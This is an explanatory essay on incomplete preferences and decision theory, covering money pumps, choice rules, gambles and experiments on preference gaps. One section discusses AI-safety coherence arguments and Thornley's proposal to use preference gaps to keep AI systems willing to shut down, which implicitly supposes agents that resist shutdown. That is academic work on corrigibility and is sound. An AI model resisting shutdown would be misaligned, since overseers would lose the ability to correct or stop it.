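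Hara and colleagues suggest thinking of each function as one of a person's rational "selves". This is a natural way to picture someone torn between two careers, but the theorem doesn't support taking it literally. Many different sets of functions represent the same preferences, so we can't infer how many selves, or values, a person has from the number of functions in a set. The set could equally well describe a committee whose members each rank all the options, and which prefers one option to another only when every member does.

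The theory also gives little guidance on what to do when the functions disagree. Bewley's inertia is one answer, but it needs a status quo. Another is caution. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* shows how a person could use the same set of functions to fill the gaps in their preferences. For each function, they work out what sum of money, received for certain, would be as good as the lottery, and they then judge the lottery by the lowest of these sums. This produces complete preferences, but it depends on money as a common measure, and a choice between two ways of life may not have one.

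The axioms don't settle whether the compromise C is an acceptable choice. The person prefers none of the other three futures to it, so in that sense it is acceptable. But no weighting of work against family makes C the best of the four, because either A+ or B always comes out ahead. A coin toss between A+ and B, with an expected score of 5.5 on each standard, is also better than C on both. The person therefore has an option they prefer to C only if they can toss the coin instead of picking one of the four futures outright.

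## Is it irrational to leave futures unranked?

Someone with a preference gap can make two trades that don't go against their preferences and still end up with something worse than they started with. Suppose a person has the slightly improved job abroad (A+), and somebody offers to swap it for a life near their family (B). They don't prefer A+ to B, so they may accept. Then somebody offers them the ordinary job abroad (A) in exchange for B. They don't prefer B to A, so they may accept again. They now have A, when they could have kept A+ by refusing to trade.

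Decision theorists call this a money pump, because A could be A+ minus a fee, in which case the person has paid the fee and got nothing for it. Money pumps are the standard argument against circular preferences like those of Russell's pizza diner, who would pay for each swap and keep returning to the same pizza. A person with a total ranking is safe from money pumps. Someone who was indifferent between A and B, for instance, would prefer A+ to B and refuse the first trade.

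The two trades are a weak argument on their own because, as Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the person may well stop at B, and then the would-be exploiter has only swapped one future for another. Gustafsson still thinks that anyone who makes both trades has made a mistake. The second trade can't be the mistake, because by then A+ is gone and the person doesn't rank A against B, so it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you go on to do. Trading A+ for B is therefore irrational even for someone who then keeps B, as long as they knew that A would be offered.

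A person who accepts this has an easy defence, which is to keep A+. Gustafsson's stronger money pump turns that caution against them.

### Four offers

A− is slightly worse than A, and B− is slightly worse than B. The person has a gap between every version of working abroad and every version of staying near family. (Gustafsson assumes that a gap that survives a small worsening of one option also survives some small worsening of the other.) They start with A+ and know that four offers are coming. If they accept one, they get that future and the offers stop. If they refuse all four, they keep A+.

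| Offer | What a cautious person does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A | Accepts | Refusing leads to A− or B. A− is worse than A, and B is not better. |
| 2. A− | Accepts or refuses | Refusing leads to B, which is unranked against A−. |
| 3. B | Accepts | Refusing leads to A+ or B−. B− is worse than B, and A+ is not better. |
| 4. B− | Accepts or refuses | Refusing leads to A+, which is unranked against B−. |

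The person works this out from the bottom row up, because what makes sense at each offer depends on what they expect to do afterwards. When they reach the top row, they accept A, even though they prefer A+ and could have kept it. If they are cautious in the way Gustafsson recommends, they have no other choice. He adds that an exploiter could take a large sum by stringing many such series together.

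The third step is the odd one. The person takes B because refusing it might leave them with B−, but they would get B− only by choosing it. If they are sure they would refuse B−, the danger seems imaginary. Gustafsson replies that they should be just as cautious, since he assumes nothing about what they expect to choose. He grants that his argument would fail if it were *irrational* to take B− after refusing B.

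Even if the argument works, nobody has to go through all possible futures in advance. Gustafsson thinks of a preference as a disposition to rank two options if you compared them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing the answers. Russell's film test relies on a similar idea, since the result depends on what you would say after watching.

### Remembering what you turned down

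The obvious reply is to adopt a rule against choosing any option worse than one you have already turned down, which forbids taking B− after refusing B. The economist Michael Mandler and, more recently, Sami Petersen have defended incomplete preferences with rules of this kind. Someone who follows the rule may trade A+ for B but will then refuse A.

The rule also protects someone who faces the four offers. Someone who has refused A must refuse A−, and someone who has refused B must refuse B−. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A+ or B. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so the person refuses the first offer.

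People with circular preferences can also escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, but at some point they have to turn down something they prefer. Gustafsson reasonably objects that choosing against your own preference is irrational. This objection doesn't apply to someone who keeps B instead of taking A, because they have no preference between the two.

The rule's drawback is that it makes choices depend on history. Suppose two people have the same preferences and face the same choice between A and B. One gave up A+ to get B and must not take A. The other has always had B and may take either. Gustafsson rejects this because he assumes that only the options still open should matter. He calls this assumption *decision-tree separability* and regards the lost chance of A+ as a sunk cost. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, notes that even the far-sighted agents in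 his arguments share this assumption.

The comparison with sunk costs seems a little unfair. Sitting through a bad film because you paid for the ticket makes your evening worse by your own standards, but keeping B doesn't make anything worse. The person's preferences don't tell them whether to take A or B, so it is sensible to choose by a rule that stops them from ending up with A when they could have had A+. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, argues that a rational analysis of incomplete preferences helps explain why people stick with what they have and seem to honour sunk costs.

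History also matters in some other choices that seem rational. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give the treat to Abigail. Fairness explains why the toss still matters to her. It is harder to say why someone living near their family should care that they once had A+, except that caring about it keeps them from being exploited. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about having once had A+ for its own sake.

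A money pump is also hard to set up with whole futures. Someone who moves home and then goes abroad after all has a future that contains both moves, which isn't the future they would have had by going abroad at once. The trades therefore have to happen before the person has lived any part of either future, like signing and tearing up contracts. Gustafsson explicitly assumes that the four offers are possible. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

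### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximize a utility function wastes resources or lets others exploit it. Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms. The claim that agents who violate the axioms end up worse off relies on money-pump arguments, whose assumptions could be false. The argument for completeness, for example, assumes that the agent won't follow a rule like Mandler's, but Thornley thinks a sufficiently advanced agent probably would.

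John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, give a different reason to expect complete preferences. They argue that an agent with gaps could do better by its own lights if it committed itself to filling them. (Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier, and returned to the question after Thornley proposed using gaps to keep AI systems willing to shut down.)

In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a different one only if both prefer it. These are the values they give to three of the toppings.

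| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. So the pair's preferences over mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy have the same structure as our person's preferences over A, A+ and B.

Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and are offered anchovy, and start with anchovy the other half and are offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If both give up their vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and each gains half a point on average.

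This doesn't work for all odds. If they start with anchovy three times out of four, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25 when he gives up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for David to give it up with a probability of one in three. The chance of anchovy then stays at 75%, pepperoni replaces mushroom the rest of the time, and John and David both gain again. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents whose gaps survive an improvement will tend to commit to complete preferences. They present this as a sketch rather than a rigorous argument, and it assumes that John and David expect the same offers.

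But John and David lose out only because they are short-sighted. Someone who holds A and only trades for something they prefer will refuse B, even if they know they could then trade B for A+. Thornley objects that this is a poor rule for an agent with gaps in its preferences. The agent could instead look ahead, choose a plan that it doesn't rank below any other, and stick to it. John and David's contract is a plan of this kind, and they could follow it without either of them changing their preferences.

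Wentworth and Lorell are right that such an agent would look much like one with a total ranking. If an agent can randomize among finitely many plans, any plan that can't be improved on every standard at once is the best plan under some weighting of the standards. But there are usually several such plans, each with its own weighting, and the agent may have no preference between them. Wentworth and Lorell leave that choice to bargaining between John and David. A single person torn between work and family would have to choose some other way, which Wentworth and Lorell don't specify.

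### Is the compromise ever the right choice?

People with gaps in their preferences still have to choose something. One rule, *maximality*, allows any option unless the person prefers another available option to it. A stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, developed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows only options that are best under at least one admissible weighting. Maximality allows the compromise C, which scores 4 for work and 4 for family, but E-admissibility does not.

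| Weighting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counts double | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Both count equally | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Family counts double | 10 | 20 | 12 |

Maximality allows all three futures, since none beats another in every row. E-admissibility rules out C, because C is not the best in any row. But if either A or B were unavailable, E-admissibility would allow C, because C beats B when work counts double and beats A when family does.

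Harvey Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds this implausible. If you may choose C when the only alternative is A, and when the only alternative is B, why may you not choose it when both are available? A defender of Levi can answer that someone who chooses C can't be acting on any settled view of how much work and family matter, because on every such view A or B would be better. The person might reply that they have no settled view, and that C at least keeps some of both work and family.

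A coin toss between A and B would remove the disagreement. Its average scores beat C's on both standards, so both rules would then exclude C. People can nearly always toss a coin, so the two rules would seldom disagree in practice. But this assumes that the person should prefer the toss to C, and not everyone thinks that they should.

### Take the sugar

The philosopher Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) presents a simpler problem about gambles. Let B+ be a slightly improved life near family, scoring 1 for work and 11 for family. The person still has a gap between each version of working abroad and each version of staying. They can choose either of two gambles on the same coin toss.

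| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The sweetened gamble seems clearly better. Both gambles give an even chance of working abroad or staying near family, but the sweetened one improves both futures. If it gave A+ on heads and B+ on tails, it would be better however the coin landed, and which future goes with which side doesn't seem to matter. The general principle, called *stochastic dominance*, is that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer.

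But if the coin lands heads, the plain gamble gives A and the sweetened gamble gives B+, which the person doesn't prefer to A. If it lands tails, the plain gamble gives B and the sweetened gamble gives A+, which they don't prefer to B. So they know before the toss that, once they see how the coin landed, they won't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain gamble's. This argument relies on a principle Hare calls *recognition*, which allows you to take either of two gambles if, in every state, you have no preference between their outcomes.

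One defence of recognition is that you may always adopt the attitudes you know you would have with more information. Francis and Gustafsson give a counterexample. One gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You know that you won't be indifferent between them once the coin lands, but you should be indifferent now.

Miriam Schoenfield defends the principle differently. She argues that if you are certain the sweetened gamble won't bring an improvement, a theory that requires you to take it gives weight to something other than what you get. Francis and Gustafsson answer by considering separately each thing the person cares about. On heads, the sweetened gamble is 9 points worse for work and 11 better for family. On tails, it is 11 better for work and 9 worse for family. It is therefore one point better on average for each, even though, however the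 coin lands, the person doesn't prefer the future it brings to the one they would otherwise get. This answer seems right to me only as far as the averages can be trusted, but nothing else counts against them here.

Recognition also gives a strange result in a case of Lederman's. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks, values each extra one as much as the last, and neither likes nor dislikes risk. In one gamble, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so her average gain is zero. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, so her average gain is one marble. She should prefer the second. But she doesn't rank losing four matchsticks against losing two marbles, or winning four matchsticks against winning four marbles, so recognition allows her to take the first.

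Francis and Gustafsson also argue for the sweetened gamble directly. Let W be a future worse than both A and B on every standard. Surely it doesn't matter to the person whether they get A on heads and W on tails or the reverse, and the same goes for B and W. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | W |
| Second | W | B | A |
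| Third | B | W | A |
| Fourth | B | A | W |

Each gamble after the first comes from swapping W with A or B in the one above it, so the person should be indifferent between neighbours in the table. By transitivity, they should be indifferent between the first and the fourth. The fourth is just the first with A and B swapped, so it can't matter which state gives A and which gives B. The plain gamble is therefore exactly as good as one that gives B on heads and A on tails, and the sweetened gamble gives a better outcome than that one however the coin lands.

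The argument doesn't require comparing A and B, but it does rely on the *sure-thing principle*, under which people choosing between two gambles should ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. The argument is a strong case for taking the sweetened gamble, although someone could resist it by rejecting this principle.

### A toss between two futures you don't prefer

The toss between A and B raises a harder problem, because swapping heads and tails makes no difference to it. Its average scores (5 and 5) beat C's, yet the person prefers neither A nor B to C. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes *negative dominance*, which forbids this pattern. Under this principle, you strictly prefer one lottery to another only if you strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of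 complete preferences satisfies it.

The idea is appealing because it would be strange for someone who can't choose between A, B and C to have a clear preference once the choice is between C and a coin toss over A and B. If they don't care about coin tosses as such, it is unclear where that preference would come from.

Lederman first thought the problem was the averages, which lose information about which scores occur together. A toss between a future that scores 10 on both standards and one that scores 0 on both also averages 5 and 5, but the person never has to give up work for family or family for work. They could prefer that toss to C without preferring the toss between A and B to C.

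But Lederman proves that negative dominance also conflicts with independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries, so dropping the averages isn't enough. The proof uses averages only for gambles in which a single standard varies. We can follow it with two futures, one that scores 8 for work and 2 for family, and another that scores 2 for work and 8 for family. The person prefers neither to C.

1. A toss between 0 and 8 for work, with family fixed at 4, is exactly as good as C. So is a toss between 0 and 8 for family, with work fixed at 4.
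2. By independence, an equal chance of all four of those futures is also exactly as good as C. Writing work first, they are (0, 4), (8, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 8).
3. Improve (0, 4) to (0, 8), and (4, 0) to (8, 0). The person prefers the new lottery to C.
4. In the new lottery, (0, 8) and (4, 8) differ only in work, so a toss between them is exactly as good as (2, 8). Similarly, a toss between (8, 4) and (8, 0) is exactly as good as (8, 2).
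5. By independence, the new lottery is exactly as good as a toss between (2, 8) and (8, 2). The person therefore prefers that toss to C, which violates negative dominance.

Someone with gaps like these in their preferences has to give up negative dominance, independence or the averages in the first and fourth steps. Giving up the averages doesn't help much, because Lederman shows that the conflict remains under weaker assumptions that allow each extra point to matter less than the last.

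Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance, and they give a persuasive example. Suppose a job offer lets you choose between $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and an even chance of two other packages: $100,000 with 55 days, or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package is better on both counts. If you value each extra dollar and each extra day off about as much as the last, you would presumably prefer the fixed package for that reason, even if you didn't prefer it to either of the other packages on its own.

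Lederman worries that supporting independence means fetishizing features of a gamble as a whole, by caring about them over and above its prizes. Francis and Gustafsson reply that accepting negative dominance means fetishizing the overall ranking of the prizes, by caring about it over and above the things that make the prizes good.

Lederman also develops a theory that keeps negative dominance but gives up independence. It values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes only if the person can rank all those outcomes against each other. The theory satisfies stochastic dominance, so it still implies that people should take the sweetened gamble in Hare's case. But he says it doesn't explain why independence should fail for people who have no particular attitude to risk. He ends *Of marbles and matchsticks* by admitting that he has no preference between the possible responses.

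The problem is easier for those who think that hard comparisons are vague. On each of the three weightings in the earlier table, A or B is better than C, and so is the toss. So the toss is definitely better than C, even though it is not definite which of A and B is better than C. People who believe in true gaps can't use this explanation. Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents another set of plausible constraints that no decision theory for such people can satisfy together.

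Someone with a total ranking faces none of these conflicts, which is some evidence that rational preferences are complete. Lederman doesn't think the evidence is strong. Suppose you know that neither A nor B is better for you and that they are not equally good. If a friend urged you to prefer one anyway, nothing about the two futures would support the advice. Rationality could therefore require complete preferences only if no pair of futures were like this. Difficulties in comparing gambles may be little evidence about whether the futures themselves can be ranked.

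He also mentions Richard Bradley's suggestion that people who notice a contradiction between two of their beliefs usually feel pressure to give one up, while people who notice that they can't rank two careers don't seem inclined to fill in the missing preference. This suggests that a gap in preferences is not the same kind of mistake as contradicting yourself.

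## Can choices show whether someone is indifferent or unable to compare?

Suppose an observer asks someone to choose between working abroad (A) and staying near their family (B), and accepts no other answer. The person takes A. They may prefer A, but they may also be indifferent or have a preference gap, since they had to choose one either way. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that a person with complete preferences could have made any choice that a person with a gap makes. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, agrees that one-shot choices can't distinguish indifference from a preference gap.

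Leonard Savage suggested distinguishing indifference from strict preference by adding a small bonus to the option the person turned down. Someone who is indifferent will switch for any bonus, however small, while someone with a strict preference won't switch if the bonus is small enough. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turned this into a theorem, but the theorem assumes that the person's tastes are complete. Someone who can't compare A and B but picked A may well stick with A after a slight improvement to B, and the observer would then wrongly record a strict preference.

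Several forced choices together can reveal more. If someone takes A+ (the slightly improved job abroad) over A, B over A+, and A over B, no total ranking fits, even one with ties. But a person with a gap won't always choose like this. If they pick at random whenever they can't rank a pair, they have a one in four chance of taking both B over A+ and A over B. If they face each choice five times, the chance that they do both at least once rises to 94%. Someone who always settles hard choices by the same habit, such as going abroad, will never show this pattern.

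### Eliaz and Ok's criterion

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, consider every option a person *might* choose. An option is choosable from a menu if the person would be willing to take it from that menu. The table shows which options are choosable for two people who both prefer A+ to A.

| Menu | Indifferent between A and B | Gap between B and both versions of A |
|---|---|---|
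| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The standard test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. Suppose a person would choose A from some menu that includes B. WARP requires that whenever they would choose B from a menu that includes A, they would choose A from it too. According to *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023), a person's choices satisfy WARP if and only if they always choose the best options on some complete and transitive ranking.

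The person with the gap violates WARP. They are willing to choose A when B is the alternative, and they are willing to choose B from all three, so WARP requires them to be willing to choose A from all three, but they aren't because they prefer A+ to A.

Eliaz and Ok replace WARP with a weaker axiom, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. It requires A to be choosable from a menu if A passes a test against *every* option the person would choose from that menu. A passes against an option if the person would ever choose A with that option available. A passes against B but fails against A+, so the person may leave A out. Choices that satisfy this axiom fit someone with transitive but possibly incomplete preferences, who will take any option unless they prefer another on the menu.

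The weaker axiom still rules out some behaviour. Someone who would take B over A+ when those are the only options, but never takes B once A is also available, violates it. So does someone with gaps in their preferences who follows Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, which allows choosing the compromise C when the only alternative is A or B, but not when both are available. The theory can be tested only if it rules out some choices. According to *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022), any choices fit a person who may apply a different ranking to each menu.

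By Eliaz and Ok's criterion, a person is indifferent between two options if both are choosable from the pair and the person treats them alike against every third option. If both are choosable but the person treats them differently against some third option, the two are incomparable. For example, suppose A and B are both choosable, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If the person always takes A+ over A but doesn't always take A+ over B, then A and B are incomparable. This applies the small-improvement test to choices instead of judgments.

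The result depends on which third options the observer includes. Among the original four futures, the both-standards rule ranks only A+ above A, so the person treats B and C alike and the criterion classes them as a tie. If we add B+, a slightly better life near family, the person always chooses B+ over B but not always over C, which reveals a gap between B and C. The earlier choices could not have corrected the mistake because, according to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), assuming that preferences fit the criterion puts no extra restriction on what people choose from menus. An observer can therefore find a gap, but any apparent tie might turn out to be a gap once more options are added.

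The criterion also assumes that indifference is transitive. Raleigh's alternative was a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between A+ and B, but prefers A+ to A. That person would choose exactly as in the right-hand column, so choices from these menus cannot distinguish intransitive indifference from a gap. People may also have both gaps and circular preferences. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), the same data show signs of both, and nobody has yet built a model that allows both while keeping the form that standard theories of risk share.

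Eliaz and Ok illustrate their theory with Mrs. Watson, who has to choose one item for her two children to share. One child ranks the items Y, Z, X, and the other ranks them X, Y, Z. She never picks Z over Y, because both children prefer Y, but she tosses a coin between X and Y, and between X and Z. *A Madness to Her Method* (2010), a blog post, objects that she is running a small election, and that elections needn't produce rational choices even if every voter is rational. A trader could lead her from Y to X and then to Z, which she would never pick over Y. This is the money pump again. It bears on whether her choices are rational, but an observer who only wants to know whether she has a gap in her preferences can ignore it.

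### Seeing more than one choice

Observers usually see only the option a person took, not every option they would have been willing to take. Some theories say that people may take any option as long as they prefer no other available option to it. According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), such theories can be tested only if we observe every option the person would have been willing to take. Otherwise, any choice would be consistent with the person not ranking the options at all.

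One remedy is to let people select several options. Gerasimou (2021) did this in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, using menus of two to four pairs of gift cards. Participants who selected everything on a menu received one item at random, so they risked getting a worse item unless all the items were tied. Participants who selected only some of the items could later pick one for themselves, but received less cash if they picked one they hadn't selected.

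The design separates indifference from strict preference for people with complete preferences. It is less clear what a person would do if they couldn't compare the options. They might select both A+ and B because neither is better, or just one because they don't want chance to decide something important. If they select both, an observer still has to compare their answers across menus to see that they aren't indifferent.

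The other remedy is to have the person make the same choice repeatedly. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, count an option as choosable if the person takes it at least some of the time. In one of their examples, someone picks X over Y half the time and X over Z half the time, but always picks Y over Z. If this person could rank all three options and varied their choices only between ties, X would tie with both Y and Z, so Y could not be better than Z. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it much more reasonable to suppose that the person can't compare X with the other two. They caution that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be right.

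### Putting off the choice

An observer can also let people choose nothing. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2015) models people who take an option only if they like it at least as much as everything else on the menu, and otherwise postpone the choice. Someone with a gap would take A+ over A but would postpone whenever B was also available. Someone indifferent between A and B would be willing to take either. Postponement can therefore reveal a gap using only A and B, and the choices people do make never conflict with one another.

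The model assumes that people postpone only because of gaps. Gerasimou considers two other reasons, that no option is good enough and that the menu is too complicated. To check whether the options are good enough, the observer can offer A and B separately. Someone who would take either one alone, but neither when both are available, finds both good enough. To check whether the menu is too complicated, the observer can add an option that is clearly better than all the others. If gaps caused the delay, the person will now choose. If the menu was too complicated, the person should still postpone, because adding an option doesn't make it simpler.

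Postponing a choice without a penalty is only weak evidence that someone cannot compare the options, since an indifferent person may postpone too. Danan therefore added a small bonus for deciding at once, which an indifferent person should take. He assumes that people strictly prefer to postpone if and only if they cannot compare the options.

That assumption is doubtful. Someone who expects to hear next week whether their new employer is going bankrupt has good reason to give up the bonus and wait, even if they can rank all possible futures. And someone who is sure that more thought won't help has no reason to wait, even if they can't compare the options. A person who has watched both of Russell's films has nothing left to learn about them, so they would gain by waiting only if they expected to change or make up their mind. Paying to wait is therefore better evidence that someone expects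 to learn something relevant than that they have the gap Russell's critics describe.

### Keeping what you have

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, considers why people so often keep what they already have. Behavioural economists usually answer that owning something changes a person's preferences. Mandler objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. Incomplete preferences can explain the habit without assuming that preferences change. As with Bewley's inertia, a person who cannot compare A and B may keep whichever of the two they already have.

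Someone who refuses to trade A for B, and also refuses to trade B for A, could simply be indifferent between them. A better test is to offer A+, a slightly improved version of A, to someone who has B. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would accept. If they refuse, and would also refuse B when they have A, they may be unable to compare A and B.

But people can have other reasons for keeping what they have. *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* (Nebel, 2015) discusses the view that it is rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. *Rational status quo* (Gilboa and Wang, 2019) describes someone who sticks with their current choice as long as no rival theory fits past cases as well as the theory that this choice is best. Neither explanation requires a gap in the person's preferences. To check for such reasons, an observer can offer A+ to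 someone who has A. A person who dislikes change in general may refuse, while someone who only has trouble comparing A with B will accept.

Mandler's 2009 test uses a series of trades. Trading between tied options can't leave a person with something worse than they started with, so someone who willingly trades A+ for B and then B for the inferior A has revealed a gap in their preferences. *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler 2025) shows that this test is equivalent to defining two options as tied when the person ranks the same third options above both and the same third options below both.

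But someone who follows the rule against taking anything worse than an option they gave up will stop at B. Those choices fit a total ranking with B at the top. The gap shows only if they start with B on another occasion and trade it for A.

### Tossing a coin

*Randomization vs. selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that people who systematically randomize between options they can't compare can fall into a money pump, and that deliberately selecting one option can avoid the loss. Randomizing between options they are indifferent between causes no such loss. A cautious person who can't compare the options may therefore look more decisive than someone who is indifferent.

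In *Indifference or indecisiveness*, Qiu and Ong (2017) instead test whether people will pay to randomize. Participants play a game in which one person proposes how to divide €20 and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Someone offered €3 may want the money but resent the unfairness. They can accept or reject for free, or pay up to €2 to have the decision made at random with odds they choose, such as a 40% chance of accepting.

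Expected utility theory predicts that nobody will pay to randomize, because a mixture of two options is never better than the better of the two. Qiu and Ong show that several rival theories, including prospect theory, make the same prediction. A person with a gap in their preferences might pay if they cautiously judge each option by the standard on which it looks worst. A and B each score 0 on one standard, but a coin toss between them averages 5 on both. The published version of the study, *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness* (Ong and Qiu, 2023), similarly links the wish to randomize to a conflict between money and fairness.

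Once someone adopts this cautious rule, however, they have complete preferences over the options and the mixtures. Another person who was able to compare all the options from the start could have those same preferences, and would pay the same amount.

Other motives complicate the test too. Mc Kiernan (2012), in *Indifference, indecision, and coin-flipping*, defines indecision as a positive preference for leaving the choice to a device that is as unpredictable as possible. Machina's mother, who has one treat and two children, counts as indecisive by that definition, although she is indifferent and wants the coin toss only for fairness. Refusing to toss a coin doesn't rule out a gap either. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, found that people often strongly oppose settling a dilemma by coin toss even when they agree that no argument is decisive.

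### Differences too small to notice

In 1956, R. Duncan Luce described people who can't detect small differences in value. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's version, every option has a utility, and a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold. Strict preferences of this kind form a semiorder.

Suppose the threshold is 1, and the utilities are 10 for A, 10.6 for B and 11.2 for A+. The person notices that A+ is better than A, since the difference is 1.2. But B is only 0.6 away from each of them, so the person can't tell it from either. They will choose exactly like someone with a gap in their ranking, so A and B will count as incomparable under Eliaz and Ok's criterion. Yet all three futures lie on one scale, with A+ first, B second and A third. Russell could say that this person has a complete ranking but can't perceive all of it.

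A larger improvement can separate the two cases. Suppose the person notices only differences greater than 1, and that A++ is noticeably better than A+, which is noticeably better than A. Then A++ is more than 2 above A. B is at most 1 above A, since the person didn't notice that B was better. So A++ is more than 1 above B, and the person must prefer it. If someone notices each of two pay rises in a legal career but still doesn't prefer that career to the clarinet after both, a single threshold can't explain their choices.

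The threshold may differ between pairs, though. People can easily spot one extra trip home when they compare two versions of the same job, but they might miss a much bigger difference between that job and another way of life. If the threshold for such unlike options were 5, A++ could be 2.4 above A and still not be noticeably better than B. Making the improvement larger doesn't distinguish a gap from a coarse threshold, because a high enough salary makes the legal career preferable in either case. The observer learns only how wide the unranked range is.

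### Uncertain or just tired?

Uncertainty can have the same effect. Like the donor whose gift might affect the distant future, someone who can't put definite odds on being happy abroad may still be undecided after a small improvement to A. Supplying the missing facts and asking again would show whether uncertainty was the cause, but nobody can do that for two whole lives.

People also make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and a single slip can change the result of a test that checks whether someone *always* chooses A+ over A. If a person has at least a small chance of picking any option from any menu, their choices formally fit indifference between all options. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of a person who takes one option over another 99% of the time. This person is far more likely to prefer the first option and occasionally slip than to be indifferent.

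How often people choose each option can help show whether they are indifferent or unable to compare. Suppose someone takes A+ over A 95% of the time and A over B 50% of the time. If the chance of choosing an option depends only on how much better or worse it is than the alternative, A and B must be equally good, so the person should also take A+ over B 95% of the time. If they do so only 55% of the time, simple noise does not explain their choices.

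But noise, like the threshold, may be greater when the options are very different, and then a complete ranking might produce the 55%. Ok and Tserenjigmid also show that some standard models of variable choice fit both a person who picks among options they can't rank and a person who has a complete ranking but occasionally tries something lower on it.

The table compares the four explanations and leaves out slips. "Ignorance" means the person has a ranking of futures but doesn't know enough to apply it, and can't put definite odds on the possibilities. The last row marks the cases that no choice data can distinguish from a gap.

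| Test | Indifference | Gap | Ignorance | Unnoticed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| A+ or B | A+ | Either | Either | Either |
| A++ or B | A++ | Either, if the gap is wide enough | Either, if enough is unknown | A++, if one threshold applies to all pairs |
| Bonus for choosing between A and B now | Takes the bonus | May wait, if they expect to make up their mind | May wait, if they expect to learn more | Takes the bonus, unless a closer look might help |
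| Has B and can trade it for A+ | Trades | May keep B | May keep B | May keep B |
| Small fee to toss a coin between A and B | Refuses, unless they value the toss itself | May pay, if cautious | May pay, if cautious | Refuses, unless they value the toss itself |
| A+ or B, with all the facts | A+ | Either | Whichever they turn out to prefer | Either, until they can detect smaller differences |
| Can choices separate it from a gap? | Yes, if indifference is transitive | – | No, if nobody can supply the missing facts | No, if the threshold is high enough for unlike options |

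## What have experiments found about gaps in people's preferences?

Experiments have found signs of gaps in people's preferences even when they choose between small gambles, headphones or gift cards. In most of the studies, at least a third of participants show these signs, usually in a small share of their choices. The cause is harder to establish, because missing information, mistakes and a liking for coin tosses can all produce similar behaviour.

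### "I don't know how I rank them"

The most direct way to look for gaps in people's preferences is to ask them. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, showed 639 Americans pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, while another paid $14 if it wasn't and $2 if it was. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble above the other, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. In a separate round, they had to pick one gamble from each of the same pairs.

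Experimenters have difficulty rewarding people for honestly saying they can't rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn from their answers and then choose between two new gambles for them. The algorithm would ignore any pair they said they couldn't rank, so they had a reason to rank a pair only if they preferred one option or considered the two equally good. Everyone earned $5, and one in ten also received a bonus that averaged about $12.

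Thirty-nine percent of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but on average they did so for only about three of the 50 pairs. The other 61% ranked every pair. People seem to have distinguished gaps from ties. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also reported ties more often between similar gambles, and gaps more often between very different ones.

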